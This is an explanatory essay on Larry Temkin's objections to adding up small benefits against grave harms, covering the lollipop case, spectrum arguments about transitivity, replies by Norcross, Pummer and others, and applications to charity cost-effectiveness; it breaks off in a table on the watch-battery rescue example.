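# Larry Temkin's case against adding up small benefits

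## Temkin's cases against adding up small benefits

Many public and private choices set small gains for a great many people against a heavy loss for a few. One common way to compare the results is to put a number on each gain and loss and add them up. The American moral philosopher Larry Temkin argues that this method sometimes leads to the wrong choice. The dispute is about whether enough tiny benefits, given to enough people, can outweigh the ruin of one person's life.

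Philosophers call the method additive aggregation. It ranks outcomes by the sum of all the benefits and harms in them, whoever they fall on. Suppose an outcome O contains n people, and w₁ is the first person's well-being over a whole life, w₂ the second person's, and so on. Then the value of the outcome is

V(O) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The formula's result doesn't depend on who has what. Two people at 50 each come to 100, and so do two people at 99 and 1. Under total utilitarianism, the best-known view of this kind, the outcome with more total well-being is always better, and outcomes with the same total are equally good.

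It is not obvious that well-being can be summed. We can add lengths because we can lay two rods end to end and measure the result. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel looks for a comparable operation for combining different people's well-being, and concludes that all the candidates commit us to highly controversial claims about the good. Temkin's objection does not depend on this difficulty, because he can grant that the sums exist and still deny that they determine which outcome is better.

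Temkin, a student of Derek Parfit, set out his objection at length in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), where he also uses it to question whether "better than" is transitive. He applied parts of it to charity and foreign aid in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022). He calls the principles he favours "anti-additive-aggregationist". An anti-additive principle, for short, is one on which the outcome with the smaller sum is sometimes better.

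### Lollipops for Life

Temkin's best-known case inspired the cover art of *Rethinking the Good*. He describes two outcomes in the 2019 article *Being Good in a World of Need*, a forerunner of the later book of the same title. In outcome A, countless people live very long lives that satisfy them in every way that matters and include a great many licks of lollipops. One innocent person suffers unbearable agony for eighty years without a break and then dies slowly and alone. In outcome B, the same countless people live the same lives, except that each has one lick fewer, and the innocent person escapes the agony and lives a full, rich life.

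Under additive aggregation, enough extra licks can outweigh the victim's loss. Suppose one lick is worth a millionth of a unit of well-being, and the victim is 10,000 units worse off in A than in B. With a billion people, the extra licks in A add up to 1,000 units, so B has the higher total by 9,000. With ten billion people, the totals are equal. With eleven billion, A's total is higher by 1,000 units, so total utilitarianism ranks A as the better outcome.

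The figures are invented, but changing them only moves the crossing point. If a lick is worth a thousandth as much, A has the higher total after ten trillion people. If the victim loses L and each lick is worth e, the crossing point is L ÷ e people, which is finite as long as L is finite and e is greater than zero. A total utilitarian could avoid the result only by saying that one more lick is worth nothing to the person who enjoys it, which is hard to believe.

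Temkin says that most people refuse to rank A above B, however large the number, and that this includes most consequentialists, who think that we should judge acts by how good their outcomes are. Total utilitarians don't dispute this claim about people's opinions, but they deny that those opinions are a good guide to which is better.

Still, a larger population in A would not weaken the reason for preferring B. If A grew by another billion people, there would be a billion more licks, but none of the newcomers' lives would go noticeably better for having had one. The most that anyone gains from A would still be one lick in a long and happy life, and the most that anyone loses would still be a lifetime of agony. Someone who prefers B because of how these gains and losses affect people's lives would therefore have no new reason to change their mind. Temkin's article *Rethinking the Good* (2014),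 a short companion to the book, rejects the utilitarian ranking because people care about how well-being is distributed and how that distribution affects lives, as well as how much well-being there is.

Temkin's claim applies only to some comparisons, as Kraut points out in a review of *Rethinking the Good*. Suppose a treatment could send a cancer into remission in a small group of patients, or a slightly less serious cancer in a much larger group. Temkin agrees that the second result is better if the second group is large enough, because the two benefits are close in kind. He thinks numbers stop counting only where one benefit is low enough in quality and the other high enough. Then a fairly small number of people with the greater benefit makes for a better outcome than "virtually any number" with the lesser one. Temkin gives no figure for "low enough" or "high enough", and the word "virtually"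 allows for some exceptions.

Anyone who accepts this verdict has to explain how the goodness of the licks combines, if it doesn't add up. The total might approach a ceiling, so that each further lick contributes less than the one before. That is awkward, since the eleven-billionth person enjoys the lick as much as the first. Or a flourishing life might belong to a higher class of goods, which no number of licks can match. *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, a reply to Temkin by two philosophers at the University of St Andrews, mentions this second idea as one standard explanation of the lollipop judgement. It also mentions the idea that the well-being of the worst-off person has special importance.

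That last thought supports the judgement that no number of licks would be enough only if the victim has absolute priority, or something close to it. If a unit lost by the victim counts a thousand times as much as a unit gained by anyone else, the crossing point just moves from ten billion people to ten trillion.

### Spreading burdens over many people

Few real decisions weigh a lick against eighty years of agony, but Temkin's second principle, the Disperse Additional Burdens View, applies much more widely. It says that, when additional burdens fall on different people, it is generally better for a larger total to be spread over vastly more people, so that each has only a "relatively small" burden to bear within her life, than for a smaller total to fall on a few people who each bear a substantial burden.

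Temkin gives the example of an aid group that can either give a village farming equipment, which would relieve the hunger of 1,000 people for fifty years, or give grain to 4,000,000 people, which would relieve their hunger for one week. The equipment provides 1,000 × 50 × 52 = 2,600,000 person-weeks of relief. The grain provides 4,000,000, which is over 50% more. Many people nevertheless think the outcome with the equipment is better, and the Disperse Additional Burdens View supports that judgment. Choosing the equipment leaves a larger total burden, but that burden is spread across four million people as one hungry week each, whereas choosing the grain leaves a thousand people hungry for fifty years.

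This example is a weaker objection to total utilitarianism than it looks. Total utilitarians add up well-being, and weeks without hunger are only a proxy for it. Fifty years of secure food probably do more for a person than 2,600 separate weeks would do for 2,600 people, because children grow properly and stay in school, and adults can plan for next year. If the average week in the village is worth even 1.6 times as much as an isolated week elsewhere, the equipment produces more total well-being, and a total utilitarian can choose it. Total utilitarianism conflicts with choosing the equipment only if we stipulate that the weeks are equally valuable to their recipients, or increase the number of people receiving grain until the grain produces the larger sum. It is much less clear what most people would say about the example after either change. The lollipop case doesn't have this problem,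 because if a lick has any positive value, however small, enough licks will produce the conflict.

The two cases also support different claims. Lollipops for Life supports the claim that no number of trivial benefits can make up for a grave harm. The hunger case supports a claim about how burdens are best spread, and the benefits on the losing side are not trivial, since a week without food is serious. This claim allows that the number of weeks can matter. A person might choose the equipment over four million weeks of relief but choose the grain when it would provide four hundred million, and still give some weight to how concentrated the burdens are.

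So a reader can accept one claim and reject the other. Someone might hold that licks never add up to anything important but that weeks of hunger do, and therefore favour the grain. *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* argues that even if the lollipop case gives strong reason to reject total utilitarianism, it gives no compelling reason to accept the Disperse Additional Burdens View, because the lollipop judgement can be explained in other ways. That seems right. Temkin presents the lollipop case while defending the broader principle, but the principle needs separate support.

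### Adding up within a single life

A familiar explanation of what is wrong with adding is that it ignores the boundaries between people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls complained that utilitarianism takes a rule that is reasonable for one person and applies it to a whole society. It makes sense for me to put up with an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, since I am the one who benefits. If I suffer the hour of pain so that you get the relief, nothing compensates me for it. Robert Nozick made a similar complaint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons, and it suggests that adding is acceptable within a life but objectionable across lives.

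Temkin (2008), in *Aggregation Within Lives*, argues that the separateness of persons is not the whole source of the objection to adding up benefits. Rawls and Nozick did not challenge a view of self-interest that goes back at least to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, on which a life is better the more good it contains, summed over all its moments. If the separateness of persons were the whole source, this view should be unobjectionable, because it adds up goods within one person's life. But Temkin thinks that adding often gives deeply implausible results within a single life too.

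Temkin's main example comes from the second volume of *The Nature of Existence*, by the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, published posthumously in 1927. It compares a flourishing human life that lasts a million years with an oyster-like life that contains almost nothing except faint pleasure. If a year of the first is worth 100 units and a year of the second is worth a thousandth of a unit, the oyster-like life contains more good after more than 100 billion years, and so is the better life under the additive rule. Temkin reports that most people firmly believe the flourishing life would be better for the person living it, however long the oyster-like life lasted. People respond similarly to a companion case, a choice between two years of torture and one extra mosquito bite a month for the rest of a very long life.

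Temkin suggests that part of the misdiagnosis comes from confusing compensation with what he calls moral balancing. Compensation concerns whether the person who bears a loss also gets the gain, while balancing concerns whether the gain is enough to outweigh the loss. In the oyster case, whoever gives up the flourishing years is compensated with the oyster years, yet the trade still looks terrible. The problem seems to be the balancing, and it doesn't depend on any boundary between persons.

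Utilitarians sometimes defend adding benefits and harms across people by comparing it to prudence. They say that a sensible person weighs tomorrow's pains equally with today's, and a moral person should likewise weigh a stranger's pains equally with his own. This comparison supports adding across people only if prudence works by adding within a life. If Temkin is right that prudence also depends on how good and bad things are arranged within a life, then treating everyone's interests as if they belonged to one enormous person would not lead to total utilitarianism.

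Nobody lives for 100 billion years, which weakens the example, because it's hard to be confident about what would be good for a creature that did. The oyster at the end might not even be the same individual as the oyster at the beginning in any way that should matter to it. Temkin knows that long lives worry people, and points out that he can build related arguments from many people who live at the same time. That is a fair answer for most of his purposes, but it doesn't help much here, because an argument about many people cannot show that adding fails within one life. The case against the separateness of persons as the *whole* explanation therefore depends on how far one trusts judgements about such long lives, or on finding examples with shorter, more ordinary lives that support the same point.

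### The Repugnant Conclusion

Temkin groups these cases with a more famous one. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit showed that additive views lead to what he named the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger population whose existence would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. The arithmetic is the same as before. Ten billion lives at 100 units each total a trillion units, and just over ten trillion lives at a tenth of a unit each total more.

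Lollipops for Life does resemble the Repugnant Conclusion, but the Repugnant Conclusion compares populations of different sizes, so the comparison depends partly on whether it is good to bring additional people into existence. Someone could resist Parfit's conclusion by denying that it is, or by ranking populations by average well-being. Neither response affects Lollipops for Life, because the same people exist in A and in B, and when the number of people is fixed, the outcome with the higher total always has the higher average too. The eleven billion licks favour A on both measures. Lollipops for Life is therefore a cleaner test of addition by itself.

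### Which outcome is better, and what people owe each other

All of these claims are about outcomes. Kraut says an impartial observer has reason to hope that B comes about rather than A, even if nobody can choose between them. What a particular person ought to do is a separate question, and the answer may depend on promises, family ties, or whether the person would have to harm someone.

The best-known case of this kind outside Temkin's work is about how people should act. T. M. Scanlon, a Harvard philosopher, describes it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is in severe pain. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that a great many people are watching, but waiting until the match ends would leave him suffering for another hour. Most people think the rescuers should go in immediately, however large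 the audience.

Scanlon explains why we have to help Jones without ranking the outcomes. On his view, an act is wrong if every set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may reject a principle only for reasons of their own, and so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, we compare complaints one at a time. Jones can complain of an hour of severe pain, and each viewer can complain of missing part of a match. No viewer's complaint is as strong as his, and the viewers cannot combine theirs. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that the uninterrupted match would produce more good overall. Someone could also agree with Temkin that the outcome in which Jones gets help is better, but think that Scanlon is wrong about why we have to help him.

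The two views differ more sharply when the harms are close in size. The encyclopedia gives an example based on Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. Scanlon's method compares complaints one at a time, so it seems to favour the single person, who has the strongest complaint, over the million. Temkin thinks numbers should count when harms are almost the same in kind, as they are here, so he can say that the suffering of the million is far worse.

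Choosing between saving one life and saving five raises a related difficulty. If a lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks, and one swimmer is trapped on the first and five on the second, each of the six has the same complaint about being left to drown. Some followers of Scanlon have concluded that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Others look for a way to let the extra people count without adding their complaints together, and Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also looks for a justification of aggregation that starts from individuals. The difficulty doesn't arise for a view that compares outcomes, since five deaths are a worse outcome than one.

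Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, says that his original formulation now seems to him to have serious problems. He is also inclined to agree with Parfit that the reason to relieve someone's pain can vary with how badly off that person would be without help. This explains the transmitter room case differently, since Jones then has the stronger claim partly because he is in agony while the viewers are comfortable at home.

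A similar question arises about Temkin's hunger case, where an aid group has to choose whom to help. People who favour the village may be judging that helping it has the better outcome, or that the group should not leave a thousand people to go hungry for fifty years, whatever the totals are. *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* notes that one could recast the Disperse Additional Burdens View as a principle about which actions to choose. Lollipops for Life is less open to this reading because nobody in it acts, and readers are asked only to judge which of two worlds is better.

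## The case for adding, and whether refusing is consistent

The best argument for adding starts from judgements that opponents of adding share. Almost everyone agrees that a very large number of sprained ankles is worse than one broken ankle. Someone who accepts enough judgements like that, each ranking many slightly milder harms as worse than one more serious harm, seems bound to accept that some number of trivial harms is worse than a grave one.

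### From one death to many headaches

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that it is hard to keep believing that one premature death is worse than any number of mild headaches. Death can't outrank any number of headaches merely because it is worse than one. A mild ankle sprain is also worse than a headache, and nobody thinks that one sprain is worse than billions of headaches. In the same way, enough sprains are worse than a broken ankle, and so on up to some terrible mutilation, enough cases of which are worse than one death. One death is therefore less bad than n₁ mutilations, which are less bad than n₂ cases of some slightly lesser harm, and so on down to N headaches.

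The last move relies on transitivity, the principle that if A is better overall than B, and B is better overall than C, then A is better overall than C. Given transitivity, one death is less bad than N headaches. One could avoid this conclusion by saying that death is worse than any number of any lesser harm. Norcross replies that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He finds a break lower in the chain even less plausible.

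Norcross concludes that, for a consequentialist, killing an innocent person to prevent enough headaches would be permissible. People who think there are limits on what we may do to someone can agree that enough headaches are worse than one death and still reject the killing.

He also thinks the ranking is less shocking than it sounds. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives every year, mostly at the expense of convenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. This comparison seems weaker than the chain, because drivers share both the risk and the convenience. Each driver can think the higher limit is worth the risk to herself, whereas the person who dies so that others can avoid headaches gets nothing.

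A later article, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998), argues in only two steps that one death is better than five million people each having a moderate headache for twenty-four hours. First, one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since on average five of them would die. Second, it is better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have the headache. Five million is fewer people than live in London, so nobody can dismiss the argument by saying that the numbers are unimaginable. Its weak point is that the first step counts expected deaths in the whole group, while the second seems to rest on what each person would prefer for herself. An opponent of adding can question whether both judgements belong in one ranking.

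### Why adders distrust judgements about huge numbers

Many people will still feel sure that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Adders try to explain this feeling away. Pummer (2017) notes in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* that the philosophers John Broome and Michael Huemer, among others, argue that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable.

Huemer's explanation is that people judge how bad something is by how much aversion they feel when they think about it. Even if a billion years of pain is a thousand times worse than a million years, nobody feels a thousand times more aversion to it, because there is a limit to how much aversion anyone can feel. Once the number is large, increasing it further barely changes the feeling. People also feel so little aversion to a tiny harm, such as one headache, that they are tempted to count it as zero, which would make any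 number of headaches add up to zero.

If Huemer is right, our confidence about the headaches is poor evidence against adding, because we would feel just as confident if adding were correct. But that doesn't show that adding is correct. Someone who refuses to let lollipop licks outweigh a life of agony can say that the number of licks makes no difference because no one's life goes noticeably better, which would also explain why their answer stays the same as the number grows. The positive case for adding therefore rests mainly on the chain.

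### Two years of torture or one more mosquito bite

Temkin takes such chains as seriously as Norcross does. He calls them spectrum arguments and credits the philosopher Stuart Rachels with the first one that challenged transitivity. In the short article *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin builds one from two questions he has asked lecture audiences for years.

Temkin first asks whether it would be better to have a pain for some time or a slightly less intense pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter pain. He then asks people to imagine two very long lives. One contains fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, after which a pill removes every memory of the pain and no other effects remain. The other contains sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone prefers the life with sixteen bites, however long the lives are.

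Temkin estimates that "well over 95%" of the thousands of people he has asked gave the usual answer about the bites. At a lecture in 2012, an audience of about forty all agreed about the shorter pain, and all but one chose the extra bite. These figures are a speaker's own estimates from informal votes, and people at a philosophy lecture may answer differently from a random sample asked in private. Still, Norcross and Pummer, who both resist Temkin's argument, grant that both judgements are attractive at first sight.

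Temkin turns each judgement into a principle. Under the First Standard View, a pain is better than a slightly milder one that lasts much longer. Under the Second Standard View, intense pain that lasts long enough to badly damage a life is worse than almost any duration of a much milder pain that hardly affects the life. Both principles have counterparts for harms to different people.

Imagine a series of lives that starts with the two years of torture. In each later life, the pain is 10% less intense than in the life before and lasts three times as long. If total pain is intensity multiplied by duration, it grows by a factor of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 at each step.

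| Steps | Intensity, as a share of torture | Duration in years | Total pain, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 35% | 118,098 | about 20,600 |
| 44 | 1% | 2 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ |
| 88 | 0.01% | 2 × 10⁴² | 9 × 10³⁷ |

After 88 steps, the pain is less than a ten-thousandth as intense as it was at the start, a level that can represent the extra mosquito bite. The First Standard View implies that each life is better than the next. It follows by transitivity that the life with torture is better than the life with the extra bite, but the Second Standard View implies the opposite. The two views and transitivity therefore can't all be true.

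We can reasonably doubt anyone's intuitions about 2 × 10⁴² years, since the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Norcross raises the same doubt about a gentler version, which has a hangnail in place of the bite and ends after about 32 million years. Nobody knows what a hangnail that lasted for millions of years would be like. Two years of torture out of 32 million is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes out of an eighty-year life, or ten seconds every five years. Norcross thinks a life with that much torture would clearly not be worse than one with a hangnail throughout.

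Temkin has suggested that a dozen steps might be enough, much as we can get from red to violet through a dozen visibly similar colours. With doubling at each step, the final pain would last only 8,192 years. Norcross answers that we can't infer from colours how large the steps between pains would be, and the arithmetic supports him. If twelve steps are to reduce the intensity to a ten-thousandth, each pain must be less than half as intense as the one before. Each step would then slightly reduce the total pain even though the duration doubled, and it would no longer be obvious that the shorter pain was better.

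Temkin's other answer is that the chain can run over many people who live at the same time. In one of his examples, as Kraut describes it, ten people are very seriously depressed six days a week, or fifty people are not quite so depressed five days a week, and so on down to a vast group who feel low once a month. Nobody in this chain lives an impossible life. If there were eight levels and each group were five times the size of the last, the final group would have 781,250 members. At that size the final verdict is less certain, because it isn't obvious that ten severe depressions are worse than over nine million low days a year. If the chain went down by small steps to a truly trivial harm, the numbers would again be huge. The 88-step chain would end with about 10⁴² people.

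This answer removes the worry about strange lives but not the worry about huge numbers. Temkin's best defence is that we don't have to picture the crowd to see that none of its members loses anything important. The adders also reason about amounts they can't picture. Nobody can picture the difference between 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁴¹ years of mild pain, and we accept the steps near the end of the chain because we accept the general rule.

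Temkin used to claim that such arguments show that transitivity fails. He now thinks that claim was too strong and presents an impossibility result, which shows that the principles conflict but not which one is false. He compares himself to a juggler who cannot keep all the balls in the air and cannot bear to drop any.

Total utilitarians reject the Second Standard View. They accept each small trade and transitivity, so they must conclude that two years of torture is better than enough extra mosquito bites. Norcross tries to make this easier to accept by comparing two very long lives of equal length. One is worth living despite two years of torture. The other is filled with tasteless food, tedious work, bad company and a dirty, draughty room, and is not worth living at all. The life with torture is better, so enough minor misery can be worse than torture. Temkin can agree, because his Second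 Standard View applies only when the milder harm hardly affects a life, and the misery in Norcross's example ruins one.

### Giving up transitivity

We rely on transitivity more often than we notice. Temkin's example is a buyer who has narrowed her choice to seven cars. She compares two, discards the worse, compares the winner with the next, and finishes after six comparisons. This method is reliable only if no discarded car could be better than the eventual winner.

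Norcross shows what could go wrong if "better than" were not transitive. A runaway trolley can go down one of three tracks, where it will cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. Suppose one death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Then whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better.

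Temkin explains how this could happen by contrasting two accounts of goodness. On the Internal Aspects View, each outcome has one degree of goodness, which depends only on its own features. We could in principle give each outcome a number for how good it is, and "better than" would be transitive because "greater than" is. On the Essentially Comparative View, how good an outcome is can depend on which outcome we compare it with, because different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration matters a great deal when we compare torture with a slightly milder pain, but when we compare torture with mosquito bites, it matters much more that only the torture seriously damages the life. If the relevant factors change in this way, "better than" need not be transitive.

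A single score cannot fit all of Temkin's judgements. In earlier work he suggested that two years of torture might score 7 for badness, while no length of hangnail could score more than 1. Norcross points out that if each life in the chain is worse than the one before, the scores must rise from 7 at every step, so the hangnail must score highest.

Huemer would keep the single score and give up one of the judgements. He thinks that "x is better than y" just means that x has a higher degree of goodness, and that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing, so transitivity follows from the meaning of the words. Broome likewise treats transitivity as part of the logic of comparatives. Temkin replies that people may use "better" that way, but that there is another sense in which A is better than B when there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank A above B. Whether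 that relation is transitive depends on what reasons there are, not on a definition.

That seems a fair reply, but Huemer has another argument that does not depend on definitions. It concerns a chain of 100 pains, each worse than the one before, with the first also worse than the last. Replacing pain 1 with pain 2, pain 3 with pain 4, and so on turns the set of odd-numbered pains into the set of even-numbered pains. Every replacement is for the worse, so the even set is worse. But replacing pain 100 with pain 1, pain 2 with pain 3, pain 4 with pain 5, and so on turns the even set back into the odd set, and every replacement is again for the worse. Each set is therefore worse than the other, which is impossible. A defender of the Essentially Comparative View could deny that replacing every part of a collection with something worse must make the whole worse, but that would mean giving up another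 principle that seems obvious.

Oscar Horta (2014), who also defends the Internal Aspects View, suggests that the two Standard Views contradict each other, and that rejecting transitivity would not solve the problem that spectrum arguments raise. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, answers that the Standard Views apply to different comparisons, so they do not contradict each other. He largely agrees that rejecting transitivity would not tell us what to choose, but says that an unhelpful conclusion may still be true.

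Ingmar Persson is more sympathetic to intransitivity and thinks it is compatible with the Internal Aspects View. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, objects that if only an outcome's own features determine its value, it must have the same value in every comparison, so the ranking will be transitive. But the Essentially Comparative View does not guarantee intransitivity. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that on its most plausible interpretations the view is only a necessary condition for intransitivity, since goodness could vary with the alternatives and still produce a transitive ranking.

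Giving up transitivity may also do less to block the spectrum argument than it seems to. Pummer gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on transitivity, because it compares every pain with the same two years of torture. Some longer period of torture is certainly worse than those two years. Suppose that whenever enough pain at one intensity is worse than the two years, enough pain at a slightly lower intensity is worse too. Then, step by step, it follows that enough hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. Anyone who rejects that conclusion, even if they also reject transitivity, has to say that at some point on the scale enough pain at one intensity is worse than the two years, but no amount of slightly milder pain is.

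Nebel (2018) adds pleasures to the chain in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*. The first outcome contains one year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure, and the last contains three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain. At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, and the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. By the reasoning of the First Standard View, every outcome is worse than the one before. Yet someone who shares Temkin's judgements about torture and mosquito bites should think that the first outcome is bad and the last is good. Anything worse than something bad must also be bad, so if the first outcome is bad, the last must be bad too.

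Temkin thinks that the standards for being hairy can differ from the standards for being hairier, and he could reply that the same is true of "bad" and "worse". Nebel finds this hard to believe even of hair. It seems impossible to him that someone could desire one thing, prefer a second to it, and yet not desire the second. His argument and Pummer's make rejecting transitivity look unattractive, because it is a drastic step that leaves much of the problem unsolved.

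### Rejecting a step

Someone who refuses to add can instead keep transitivity and deny that every small trade is right. She might say that serious pain belongs to a different class from minor pain, perhaps because it stops people from pursuing what matters to them. She can hold that a long enough period of serious pain is worse than any amount of minor pain without saying the same of a single moment.

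This view implies a threshold somewhere in the table's chain. Suppose it falls between steps 40 and 41, where the intensity of the pain drops from about 1.5% to 1.3% of torture. Then some period of pain at the higher intensity is at least as bad as any period at the lower one, even a period a trillion times as long. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity to intensity and finds it very implausible.

She could avoid that by saying that extra duration matters less and less, so the badness of a long pain approaches a ceiling. Then a pain that had already lasted long enough would be hardly any worse if it lasted a thousand times longer, which Pummer also finds very hard to accept. Huemer points out a further odd consequence of views of this kind when they are applied to many people. If the total badness of headaches has a ceiling, how much worse your headache makes the world depends on how many headaches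 people had in ancient Egypt.

Vagueness might make the threshold less sharp. The chain looks like a sorites argument, which exploits a vague word such as "tall". One millimetre never seems to make the difference between tall and not tall, but enough millimetres do. Temkin argues that spectrum arguments are different, because their steps are clearly perceptible and people rank neighbouring outcomes with confidence. Kraut thinks Temkin's argument on this point succeeds completely.

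Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, gives a counterexample to the general claim that vagueness cannot explain what goes wrong in spectrum arguments. In the example, one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. The sequence starts with an ecstatic pleasure, and each later pleasure is slightly less intense and lasts twice as long. Each seems to outdo the one before, yet the last is barely noticeable and so cannot outdo the first. The fault clearly lies in the vague word "ecstatic", even though every step includes a large and obvious change in duration. Thomas leaves open whether vagueness is the best diagnosis of every spectrum argument. Nebel tentatively favours that diagnosis for his own argument.

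Other philosophers say that some neighbouring outcomes are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue that, in the chain leading to the Repugnant Conclusion, some populations are only "almost better" than the ones before them. "Almost better" is not transitive, so the chain does not establish the conclusion.

Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, find that vagueness and incommensurability can each block the argument, but that in typical cases they must take a "radical" form. This means that somewhere in the chain, a slightly milder pain would not be determinately worse than the one before it, however much longer it lasted. That is hard to believe, though less so when nobody can say where the point lies, and it involves no contradiction. A person can therefore refuse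 to add and keep transitivity, as long as she does not also insist that every small trade in the chain is right.

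## Many small harms together, and the cost-effectiveness of aid

Aid donors have to compare benefits as different as a child's survival and a slightly higher income. Effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good and then do it, usually put the benefits on one scale and add them up. Temkin has supported effective altruism, and helped to launch two university chapters of Giving What We Can, one of the movement's organisations. But he doubts that adding always identifies the better outcome, and he worries that donors who each act for good reasons might do harm together.

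### How charity evaluators add up different benefits

In 1996, as Temkin notes, the World Health Organization adopted the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, as its standard measure of ill health. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to disability. Each condition has a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for death, so two years with a condition weighted 0.5 equal one DALY. If someone dies forty years early, the loss is 40 DALYs. The total is the same if 40,000 people each spend a year with an ailment weighted 0.001. Lollipops for Life makes this kind of equivalence hard to believe.

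The charity evaluator GiveWell (2025) uses a broader scale that includes income. It assigns 1 unit to doubling one person's consumption for a year, 2.3 to preventing a year of healthy life lost to disability, and 134 to saving a five-year-old's life. GiveWell multiplies each value by the number of people who benefit and adds up the results. In one of its simplified examples, 100 children are treated for clubfoot, which has a disability weight of 0.237, and they benefit for fifty years. Their treatment is worth 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units. Saving the lives of 100 one-year-olds, at 127 units each, is worth 12,700.

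GiveWell adds small income gains and prevented deaths together when it evaluates bed nets that protect people from malaria. In its *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), preventing the death of a child under five counts for 116 units. Preventing a case of malaria in someone under 15 counts for 0.23, because the child will probably earn a little more as an adult. About 500 prevented cases therefore count as much as one prevented death. Rethink Priorities, a research group that reviewed the evidence, says GiveWell assumes that each childhood case reduces adult income by 1%. In Uganda, higher incomes make up 32% of the modelled benefits, and preventing the deaths of children under five makes up 59%.

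Nets provide both benefits, so nobody has to choose between them. But suppose one programme would prevent 100 deaths of young children, and another would prevent no deaths but 60,000 milder cases of malaria. On these weights, the deaths come to 11,600 units and the milder cases to 13,800. Someone who adds up benefits would therefore choose to prevent the milder cases, while Temkin's principles seem to support choosing to prevent the deaths. Still, preventing a milder case is a much larger benefit than a lick of a lollipop. It is worth 0.23 units, about as much as twelve weeks of doubled consumption, which matters a lot to someone very poor. The case is closer to Temkin's example of weeks of hunger, where it is less clear that the number of people stops mattering.

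Someone who ignored the income gains would still want to fund the nets. GiveWell estimates that nets in Uganda do 15.5 times as much good per dollar as giving people cash, and without the income gains the figure would be about 10.5. Later changes have made GiveWell's estimates for different charities more alike. Long-term income gains now average 20–32% of the benefits across its top charities, according to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* explains that its weights have led it to spend more on health than on raising incomes. In practice, adding up benefits as GiveWell does often favours preventing the grave harms that Temkin wants donors to put first.

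Temkin's view doesn't affect comparisons between more and fewer of the same benefit. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes GiveWell's largest grant so far, made in 2026, which GiveWell expects to prevent about 67,000 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the same money would prevent only 30,000 deaths elsewhere, the grant to the DRC has the better outcome, and we don't need to add up trivial benefits to see that. Much of the advice that effective altruists give donors relies on comparisons of this kind.

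Some people in the countries where GiveWell works refuse to trade lives for income at all. GiveWell funded a survey of about 2,000 people in Ghana and Kenya in 2019. About 38% of respondents always chose to save children, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025). IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes smaller pilots from 2025, in which about a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh one more child's life.

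These answers are only weak evidence for the lollipop judgement, though they resemble it. Doubling a poor person's consumption is not a trivial benefit, and GiveWell suspects some people gave the answer they thought sounded virtuous. In the pilots, nearly everyone also refused any amount of cash in place of access to family planning for one young woman. IDinsight recognises that many respondents may have been rejecting the question rather than ranking a grave harm above any number of small ones.

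### The drowning child and the watch battery

Temkin thinks people who rightly ignore tiny harms one at a time may cause a great harm together. In his example, a woman called Uhuru sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage. If she dives in with the watch on, its battery will leak toxic chemicals into the water that a million people drink, leaving each of them very slightly worse off.

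Clark and Pummer's *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* assigns a burden of 10,000 units to the child who suffers brain damage and 1 unit to each person who drinks the pollution from one watch. In its example, 30,000 people are in Uhuru's position, each with a different child to save.

| | One rescuer | 30,000 rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| Burdens if they remove their watches | 10,000 to one child | 10,000 to each of 30,000 children |
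| Total | 10,000 | 300 million |
| Burdens if they dive in at once | 1 to each of 1,000,000 drinkers | 30,000 to each of 1,000,000 drinkers |
| Total | 1 million | 30 billion |

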